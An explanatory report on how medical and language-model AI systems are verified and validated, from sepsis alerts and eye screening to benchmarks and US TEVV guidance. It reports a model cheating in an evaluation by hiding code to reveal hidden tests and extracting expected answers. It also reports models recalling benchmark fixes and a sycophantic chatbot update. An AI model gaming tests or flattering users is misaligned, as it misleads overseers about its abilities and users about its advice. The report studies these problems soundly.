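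With alerts set to go off at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It caught only 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, which made up 12% of the flagged stays. Doctors had given antibiotics promptly in all but 183 of those 843 cases, so the hospital would have had to look into about 38 flagged stays to find one in which the alert could have led to earlier treatment.

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from the choice of outcome. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The Michigan team also used clinical signs and their timing. The study shows that the model was poor at predicting what the Michigan doctors cared about, but because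 the two analyses defined sepsis differently, it doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost by moving to a new hospital.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other external validations of the model gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A buyer who had read only the most favorable validation would have greatly overestimated how well the model performs.

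Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. To compare them fairly, the researchers chose the threshold in each system that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

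| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version of the sepsis model did better than the old one at every site. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The alert thresholds also differ so much between sites that a hospital can't safely copy another's. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

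*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* says that Epic trained the new version on a definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. The 2026 study used the same definition to score the predictions, which probably favoured the new version over the old. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

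In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so Thailand screens people with diabetes by photographing their eyes. Google developed a model to grade the photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the model with human graders on 25,326 images from the national programme. All the images were "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge, so the comparison couldn't show what would happen to photographs that were unclear.

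Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses in eleven Thai clinics that used the system. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken properly. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, including some that nurses thought they could read themselves. Patients whose images were rejected were told to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean taking a day off work even if their eyes were healthy. Slow internet connections also delayed screening, because the software sent each image to a remote computer.

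Refusing to grade a blurred photograph is sensible, and a specification might well require it. In these clinics, however, it meant that patients had to travel because the lighting was poor. The researchers could learn this only by watching the nurses work, since a set of labelled images contains no information about blinds, internet speeds or bus fares.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a study that ran in Thailand from December 2018 to March 2020. The study was prospective, meaning that it enrolled patients first and then followed what happened. Among the 7,651 patients analysed, the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. The programme referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), including those with ungradable images or poor eyesight. Retina specialists checked every image to protect patients, so the study is weaker evidence about clinics that use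 the system because they have no specialist.

### Medical advice from language models

Bean and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK, reported in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. Each participant read descriptions of medical problems drawn from a set of ten. For each problem, they had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some had help from one of three language models, while a control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

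The researchers also gave the same cases directly to the models:

| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either task. In the transcripts, users left out important symptoms and often didn't choose the right condition when a model mentioned it among several, which may explain the result.

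This is good evidence that a model's score when tested alone can be a very poor guide to how well people do with it. It is weaker evidence about current chatbots, because the three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from spring 2024 and a newer model might ask better questions. The participants were also acting out a case instead of worrying about their own health, which could have made them either less careful or less confused.

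Studies of newer products have so far answered narrower questions. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, again using written cases, of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and too much care in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that the chatbot is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and give more context. That is a fair criticism of the method, but it is not evidence that real conversations would go better. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, adding real people made the results much worse.

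In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), all at Google, studied people who brought their own health questions to Google's health app to prepare for a doctor's appointment. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that followed a structured plan or to one with minimal instructions. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. After the conversation, 73.8% of those with the structured chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the others. Doctors who reviewed a sample of completed conversations, without knowing which chatbot each came from, also preferred the structured one.

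Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so the study can't show whether using one is better than writing a list on paper. The outcome was how prepared patients felt, and their ratings did not correlate significantly with doctors' ratings of the same conversations. If patients and doctors disagree about which conversations were good, at least one group's ratings are a doubtful measure of whether a conversation led to a better appointment. A survey two weeks later asked about the appointment itself, but it covered only 95 of the 866 conversations.

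A trial closer to the one by Bean and colleagues has finished in China. Its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. Participants used either the language model DeepSeek or a search engine to work out what was wrong and what care they needed. Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople-large language model collaboration in China* adds that the researchers planned comparisons with the model alone and with doctors. The registry entry gives no results.

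### Comparing the methods

The main methods differ in whether anybody acts on the system's output during the study:

| Method | Who acts on the output? | What it can estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| External validation on past records | Nobody | Accuracy at a new place |
| Silent running | Nobody | Accuracy on live data |
| A/B test | Ordinary users | Effect of a change on a recorded metric |
| Randomised trial | Participants | Effect on a chosen outcome |
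| Simulation | Simulated people, or real people in a simulated setting | Behaviour in the situations its designers built |
| Proxy system | Users or testers of a similar system | Faults that the two systems may share |

#### External validation and silent running

External validation on past records is relatively cheap and puts no patient at risk. Most of the work is getting access to the records and deciding which patients really had the disease. Its weakness is that records can misstate when information became available. If a nurse took a blood sample at ten in the morning and the result arrived at noon, the record may list the result under ten. The model would then seem to have made a prediction at ten using a result that nobody had until noon.

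Silent running avoids this. The hospital connects the system to live data and stores its predictions without showing them to staff, who carry on as before. This takes months and most of the technical work of a real installation. It also raises an ethical problem when the system flags somebody who is about to become seriously ill, so the hospital should decide beforehand whether anyone may look at the predictions.

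Running a system silently, so that doctors don't see its alerts, prevents the alerts from influencing the outcomes used to evaluate them. Under the definition in the 2026 Epic study, a patient counts as having sepsis only if doctors order a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, which makes it more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues recognised this problem and thought it would have been ideal to run both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. Only the old version ran silently. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that the bias was small.

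Neither method can show whether alerts help. Nurses may ignore alerts after ten false ones in a shift, but evaluators can't observe this if nurses never see the alerts.

#### A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users version A of a product and others version B, then compares a metric that the software records automatically. Random assignment makes the groups similar apart from the version, so a large difference in the metric is probably due to the version. The test costs little once a product has many users, but some of them get the worse version, often without knowing they are in a test.

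The metric can be the wrong goal. Suppose the company behind the clinic's appointment reminders tests a new message that warns of a fee for missed appointments and includes a link for cancelling. Each version goes out for 10,000 appointments:

| | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed | 1,000 | 700 |
| Cancelled | 200 | 900 |
| Attended | 8,800 | 8,400 |

Version B reduces missed appointments by 30%, as the clinic asked, but it also leads to 400 fewer patients seeing a doctor. The clinic may still prefer version B if it can give the cancelled slots to others, but the patients who stayed away could be the ones who most needed to come. Running the test on a million appointments would only make the company more certain that B does better on the chosen metric. Somebody has to ask why the clinic wanted fewer missed appointments to discover the mistake.

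Something similar happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. According to OpenAI's later account, users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update and withdrew it within days. People may well prefer flattery in the short run, so flattery will score well on a metric based on their immediate approval.

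A/B tests are also usually short, so they suit changes whose effects appear within days, such as a clearer button. They are much less useful for learning whether a tutoring program helps children pass an exam next summer.

#### Randomised trials

A randomised trial uses the same principle with an outcome chosen for its importance, and the researchers usually publish their plan in advance and ask for consent. It is the strongest evidence that a system causes a benefit, and it can be very expensive. Suppose a proportion *p*₁ of patients die under existing care and the researchers hope to reduce it to *p*₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

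*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

In the four health systems of the 2026 Epic study, about 10% of encounters with sepsis ended in death in hospital. A trial would need nearly 13,500 sepsis patients in each group to detect a fall from 10% to 9%, and the study had only 7,401 cases altogether. Doctors who learn from alerts about some patients may also treat the others differently, so researchers often randomise whole wards or hospitals, which raises the number of patients needed even further.

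This explains why so many trials measure outcomes that appear sooner, such as time to treatment or a patient's confidence. Participants also drop out. Tan and colleagues randomly assigned 5,960 people, but only 1,656 began to use a chatbot and 802 remained in the main analysis. The results come from people who were keen enough to take part, and they may benefit more from a chatbot than most people would.

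Trials are also slow, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results appear. Research on triage tools in primary care lags even further behind AI development. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* included only four studies, and all four tools followed hand-written rules instead of using machine learning.

#### Simulations

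Simulations let testers repeat rare or dangerous situations. A developer can have a simulated child run in front of a car a thousand times, at different speeds and in different light. The main expense is building a realistic simulation, and extra runs are cheap. But the results apply only to situations that the designers thought of, in a world that behaves as they assumed. The designers have built the domain assumptions *D* from the requirements formula into the simulator, so its results can't show that *D* is true.

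Simulating people is particularly difficult. Bean and colleagues repeated their study with language models playing the patients, and the simulated patients did not predict where the real ones would fail. The simulated patients presumably described their symptoms more completely and followed advice more consistently than people do.

Simulated clinics can still expose weaknesses. *MentalHospital* (2026) put 12 language models, 8 psychiatric experts and 14 trainees through simulated consultations. On five objective measures of competence, the trainees beat the best specialised medical model by an average of 27 percentage points, and the experts beat it by 37. A model that does this badly in simulation is probably not ready for use with real patients.

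The subjective scores are harder to interpret. The experts scored 1.22 for expressed empathy, while the best models scored 2.16. Experienced psychiatrists may come across as cold, or the scoring may reward sympathetic phrases that language models produce easily. Finding out which explanation is right would require patients' judgments.

#### Proxy systems

When testing a system would be too dangerous or expensive, testers might learn something from a safer one that resembles it. Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems*, a NIST white paper, propose a procedure for this and suggest a robot vacuum cleaner as a possible proxy for a self-driving car. It has five phases:

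1. Assess how critical the real system is.
2. Find proxies that match it in their environment, purpose, operation, algorithms and development methods.
3. Test the proxies against each other and against the real system to confirm that they are similar.
4. Write "misuse cases", which describe things that could go wrong, such as a failed camera or a hacked algorithm.
5. Run the misuse cases on the proxies.

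The tests are cheap, and a broken vacuum cleaner injures nobody. Laplante and colleagues accept that a proxy is unlikely to cover everything about the real system, and say that success depends on being able to measure how similar the two are.

The main difficulty is that testers can compare a vacuum cleaner with a car only in situations that are safe for the car, yet they need the vacuum cleaner as a proxy for the unsafe ones. They have to assume that two systems which behave alike in ordinary conditions will also fail alike, and the difference in speed alone makes this doubtful. If both brake at the same rate, a vacuum cleaner moving at 0.3 metres per second stops within a centimetre, while a car moving at 30 metres per second needs 90 metres. An obstacle detector that reacts half a second late would add 15 centimetres to the vacuum cleaner's stopping distance and 15 metres to the car's.

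A table of features can easily make two systems look alike. In the white paper's example, the robot vacuum and the car both get a 9 for risk to people, on a scale from 0 to 9, and their entries differ only in social consequences.

Proxy tests are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If the vacuum cleaner fails to avoid glass doors and the car uses the same software, the car's engineers have good reason to check how the car handles glass. But they learn very little about the car if the vacuum cleaner avoids every door.

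## What a benchmark score shows

Developers of language models rely heavily on another kind of proxy, the benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 programming problems, and a model's score is the share it solves. Buyers use these scores to choose products, so it matters whether running a benchmark counts as verification, validation or neither.

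How much a benchmark score shows depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to fix bugs in its software, and a supplier's model scores 72% on SWE-bench Verified.

- If the contract requires at least 70% on this benchmark, run in a stated way, the score verifies that the model meets the contract.
- If the company has evidence that models with higher scores produce more fixes that its engineers can use, the score helps to validate the model for that job.
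- Otherwise, the company has learned only how the model compares with others that took the same test.

As with any target, deciding whether 70% was the right score to require is part of validation.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, similarly treat validity as a property of the conclusion that someone draws from a score. They write this as

*M* ∧ *A* → *I*

where *M* is the measured scores, *A* the assumptions and *I* the inference. The most modest inference is that the model would do about as well on new tasks of the same kind. For that, as with any held-out test, it is enough to have a large independent sample of tasks that played no part in training. To conclude that the model will be useful to the company, its managers need further assumptions, much as the zoo needed facts about its turnstile.

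### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated under conditions that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the quality it is said to measure, and a benchmark can be reliable without having it.

GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems. The paper that introduced it reports how much scores varied when models were run several times, which is evidence about reliability. The paper's own model also had a calculator, so a tester who doesn't provide one might get a lower score from the same model.

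GSM8K is a benchmark of school maths problems, which its creators described as useful for probing informal reasoning. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, consider it generally valid as a test of school maths, but want more clarity when people interpret the scores as evidence of logical reasoning. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model can get one wrong even if its reasoning is sound. It can also get one right by recalling the answer. Models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data, a problem known as contamination. A model that had memorised every answer would get the same perfect score each time, but the score would not measure its reasoning.

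The number of tasks also limits how reliable a score is. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, this is 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% range runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. A 2-point lead over another model could easily be due to chance, although comparing the models task by task would give a more precise answer.

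Researchers can test construct validity by checking whether benchmarks for the same quality rank models similarly, and more similarly than benchmarks for different qualities do. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, including BBQ, which is meant to measure social bias. In a typical BBQ question, a man and a woman go to the gym together and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

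Model rankings from BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with those from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks, with a difference in average correlation of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a commercial model. However, the other bias benchmarks often disagreed among themselves, so they are a weak standard for judging BBQ, and "bias" may well be several different qualities.

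The scoring format also had a surprisingly large effect on the rankings. Among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, sharing a format (such as multiple choice) predicted similar rankings better than sharing a subject. To check reliability, Desai and colleagues compared some of their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier collection of results. The average correlation (where 1 means the same order) was 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but only 0.25 on four others where a freely written answer had to match a stored one exactly. HELM's testers had put worked examples in the prompt and Desai's team had not, so the models probably formatted their answers differently. The two collections had only three models in common, so both figures are rough.

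### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues also reviewed how well the creators of language-model benchmarks deal with construct validity. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its creators made:

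| Finding | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Creators defined the quality they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| The definition was contested | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Benchmark used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Scoring relied at least partly on exact matches | 81.3% |
| Creators compared results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Creators compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
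| Creators gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The last figure is less encouraging than it looks, because the experts accepted quite weak evidence, such as the creators suggesting that their design better captured what users want. The 31.2% who made a comparison with a more realistic setting came closer to validation, but this doesn't require anyone to use a model for real work.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Two experts read each of 46 articles, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

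### When tests pass but the work isn't finished

Coding is a good case for comparing scores with usefulness, because software projects already have people who decide whether work is good enough. Each SWE-bench problem comes from a resolved issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). An automated scorer then runs tests that the model has not seen, some to check that the patch resolves the issue and others to check that everything else still works. The patch has to pass them all.

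In a real project, a patch has to do more than pass tests. Maintainers read it and decide whether to merge it into the code that everybody uses. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with this kind of judgment.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small study of 18 real tasks, which had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's patches and judged that none was ready to merge, including four that had passed every test. Of these four, one got the main function wrong, three had inadequate documentation, and none included adequate tests. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed, so the agent had probably saved some work.

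In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger study in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues, along with 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their judgment is not a very reliable measure either. METR allowed for this by dividing each acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%.

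Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the test score on average. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, but others failed to resolve the issue or broke other code.

Benchmark scores can also overstate the improvement from one model to the next. Many more of Claude 4 Opus's patches passed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but the share that maintainers would merge was barely higher. Maintainers rejected most of the additional passing patches for poor code quality.

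METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after comments from a maintainer. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old. The results do show that a company shouldn't assume a model that scores 60% will resolve 60% of its bugs.

### When correct work fails the tests

A scorer can also reject good work. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by asking engineers to remove unfair problems from an older set, with three engineers reviewing each problem. In February 2026 the company announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results of an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem.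 They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, of three kinds:

- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** demand a detail that the description doesn't mention. In one problem, the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.
- **Wide tests (18.8%)** check for extra features. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
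- **Other flaws (5.1%)** don't fit either group.

OpenAI picked problems that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16.4% of the full 500. The research institute Epoch AI had earlier estimated the share of flawed problems at 5% to 10%.

If a model could never pass those 82 problems fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Any further rise could come from models remembering the original solutions. OpenAI found signs of this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the software's release notes. Models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce details of some problems and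 fixes.

METR's maintainers found far fewer wrongly failed patches. In a small sample of patches that had failed the tests, they found valid ones for only 1 of 27 issues. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI looked at the problems most likely to be flawed. METR's main analysis assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, so it may slightly overstate the gap.

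OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public problems are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. OpenAI has an interest in how people measure its models, so an independent audit would be useful, but its explanation for the flaws is convincing. Developers write tests to check one particular patch, and benchmark creators then use those tests as a specification for every possible solution.

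### Exploiting a scorer

When tests serve as the specification, a model can pass them without doing the task, much as a program that compressed nothing could satisfy the theorem about zlib. An AI agent may also look for ways to pass the tests without doing the task.

METR estimates an AI model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counted exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a disallowed strategy as cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

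The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. The model and its attempts were the same in every row, yet the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest.

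In the requirements formula, the requirement *R* is that the model does the work, and the specification *S* is that its output passes the scorer. To infer *R* from *S*, testers have to assume that a model can pass only by doing the work. Cheating makes this assumption false, just as a worn lock let visitors into the zoo without paying. A score that counts cheating as success shows how often the model met *S*, but *S* was a poor specification.

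Counting cheating as failure gives a more sensible answer, but the original scorer couldn't enforce that rule. Testers have to look at how the model reached its output, and any cheating they miss still raises the estimate. The estimate may also be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids counting them as either successes or failures, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR relied instead on other evidence, including OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

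A benchmark score that depends on copying existing fixes is little evidence of how well a model would handle bugs that nobody has fixed yet. A programmer who finds an existing fix would be sensible to use it, but a company mostly wants help with bugs that don't have one. In METR's 2025 study, several agents found the human developer's solution online, and METR excluded those attempts. According to The Decoder, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

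### The case for benchmarks

Despite these problems, benchmarks are quicker to run and easier to repeat than field studies. An automated scorer needs no human reviewer and can test a new model on the same tasks as the old ones. METR had to pay four maintainers to review a few hundred patches, and would have to pay them again to review the next model's. METR says that benchmark scores are somewhat informative and that people can use them to compare models.

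There is also evidence that the scores reflect something broader than skill at one test. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied a leaderboard with 12 benchmarks, four of them designed to resemble paid work or tasks for agents. Among the 96 model configurations with a score on all 12, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

Part of this pattern reflects release dates, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores. When Zhu adjusted for it, that factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The remaining share supports the view that the benchmarks measure a real general ability. But Zhu compared benchmarks only with one another, and a shared weakness, such as tasks that are tidier than real work, could raise all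 the correlations.

Benchmarks are probably most useful for tracking progress over several years, when the differences between models are large. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into a single scale and finds that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed around March 2024. It also warns that test conditions often differ from those in real products.

Small differences are harder to interpret, partly because a ranking can depend on the scoring rule. In *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine learning systems in materials science*, Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and Jablonka (2025) show that changing how they score or average the same answers on ChemBench, their own chemistry benchmark, changes the order of the models. They accept that ChemBench can be used to compare models but may not measure any deeper quality.

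A company could reasonably use benchmarks to cut a list of 20 models to three, but benchmarks are a poor way to decide whether any of the three is good enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how models behave in the real world. The medical advice trial is a clear example.

### Turning a score into validation evidence

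Researchers rarely check benchmarks against the outcomes that people assume they represent, as *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) points out. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a four-step procedure from psychological testing that a company could use to do so. For the company that wants help with bugs, it might go like this:

1. **Define the inference.** Models with higher scores on the benchmark will produce more patches that the company's engineers merge.
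2. **List the conditions.** The benchmark's problems resemble the company's bugs, the models haven't seen the solutions, and patches that pass the tests are usually good enough to merge.
3. **Look for evidence for and against them.** The company gives several models the same recent bugs from its own code, and engineers judge the patches without knowing which model wrote them. It then compares their decisions with the benchmark scores.
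4. **Narrow the inference to fit the evidence.** The scores might predict success on small bugs but not on large new features.

The third step tests criterion validity, which is how well a score relates to an outcome outside the test. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) separates this from incremental validity, which is whether the score adds information beyond more general indicators of ability. If the company could predict the engineers' decisions equally well from the models' release dates, it wouldn't need the benchmark.

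The comparison needs enough models to make a close match by chance unlikely. With five models, if the benchmark had no relation to the engineers' decisions, the two rankings would match exactly or differ only by a swap of two neighbouring models about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible rankings). A weaker match could easily be due to chance. The company could include more models, or check whether the scorer and the engineers agree about individual patches.

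A reliable ranking helps the company choose between models, but to decide whether the best one is worth using, it also needs to relate scores to actual results. If its engineers merged half the patches that passed comparable tests and none that failed, a score of 72% would suggest about 36 usable patches for every 100 bugs. Whether that is enough depends on how long the engineers spend reviewing the other 64.

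The relation between benchmark scores and real results can also change over time. Alampara and colleagues use the term "phantom progress" for scores that improve without a matching improvement in real use, which can happen when developers optimise for the benchmark. METR's March 2026 study found weak evidence of this in coding. The maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but when METR included only the leading models, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. A company that has checked a benchmark against its own results should therefore repeat the check when it considers a new generation of models.

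## How TEVV processes divide the work

A company can compare benchmark scores with its own engineers' decisions, which its supplier can't do because the supplier has never seen the company's code. The supplier knows things the company doesn't, such as how it trained the model. Somebody therefore has to decide who carries out each check, and when. In US standards and defence, the whole process is usually called test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

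### NIST's concept map

The terms testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) overlap, and NIST tried to distinguish them in its 2025 outline for a TEVV standard. Evaluation is the general term for any documented determination of how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with different goals, and testing is one of many methods of evaluation.

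| Term | Place in the map | NIST's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | General term | An organisation compares software suppliers to find the best one for its needs |
| Verification | Evaluation with a particular goal | A supplier wants confirmation that its AI system meets the client's specification |
| Validation | Evaluation with a particular goal | A buyer checks that an AI system meets its business needs |
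| Testing | Method | Someone scores a system on how many inputs from a given dataset it answers as expected |

The same test can support verification or validation. NIST mentions sending a system many queries at once to see how it performs under load. Suppose a city council's chatbot answers within 2 seconds when 500 people use it at once. If the contract allows 3 seconds at that load, the result verifies that the chatbot meets that requirement. The result helps to validate the chatbot only if the council also knows that no more than about 500 residents will use it at the same time.

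Some evaluation involves no testing in this sense. For example, evaluators can break user satisfaction down into numbers that software records, such as how often people abandon a conversation, or they can survey users. The recorded measurements are easier to repeat, but may have little to do with satisfaction. NIST accepts that surveys cost more and are less precise, but thinks they can still be worthwhile.

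According to NIST, validation requires knowledge of the use case and of the "system owner", the organisation that will use the system, while verification does not. A tester who has the system and the client's specification can verify one against the other without meeting the client, but would have to learn about the client's work to validate the system. Model developers usually can't do this for every client, because they rarely know what resellers and service providers will do with a model. The final user knows the work but lacks the developer's technical knowledge.

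NIST's example of validation, in which a buyer checks a system against "its business needs", is too narrow if taken literally. An employer may be happy with a program that cuts 500 job applications to ten in a minute, but the program could be rejecting good candidates, and the applicants aren't the system owner. NIST does want "interested parties" to help set the requirements, but this can protect the applicants only if someone counts them as interested parties.

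Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, has no settled place in the map. NIST says that some uses of the term in AI conflict with each other and with its use in other fields. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA regards AI red teaming as a subset of TEVV. Red teaming can serve either verification or validation. If a chatbot's specification forbids it to reveal customers' addresses, a red teamer who obtains one has shown that the chatbot breaks its specification. A red teamer may also find a harm that nobody thought to forbid, which shows a fault in the specification itself.

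### Checks from design to operation

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, includes TEVV throughout a system's life. The last column below applies the definitions of verification and validation used so far, which are stricter than the framework's.

| Stage | Tasks NIST assigns to TEVV | Kind of check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Validate the assumptions behind the design, the data collection and the measurements, with the intended context in mind | Validation |
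| Development | Validate and assess the model | Mostly verification |
| Deployment | Validate the system and integrate it; test and recalibrate it; check user experience and compliance with legal, regulatory and ethical specifications | Both |
| Operation | Monitor, test and recalibrate; track incidents and errors; look for unexpected properties and effects; handle complaints and redress | Mostly validation; verification after each update |

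The design row covers domain assumptions, such as the false one about landing gear at Warsaw. The development row is mostly verification, despite the word "validate", because developers at this stage compare a model's scores with a target.

Deployment is the first stage at which anyone can check the actual system with its actual users. NIST notes in its outline that a component that works well in one evaluation may do worse in use because people interact with it differently. As an example of a badly chosen check, NIST describes an organisation that wants to know whether a system is secure but examines only the model. The results could look good even if the servers and networks around the model were unprotected.

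Evaluation results also go out of date. NIST treats them as tied to the time they were produced, because a system's surroundings change and some models keep learning. The operation row therefore repeats work from the earlier rows.

### Who should do the checking

NIST's framework recommends separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it. One reason is that developers want their system to pass. Even developers who test honestly can miss a fault, because the misunderstanding that caused them to write the wrong code will probably also cause them to write a test that accepts it.

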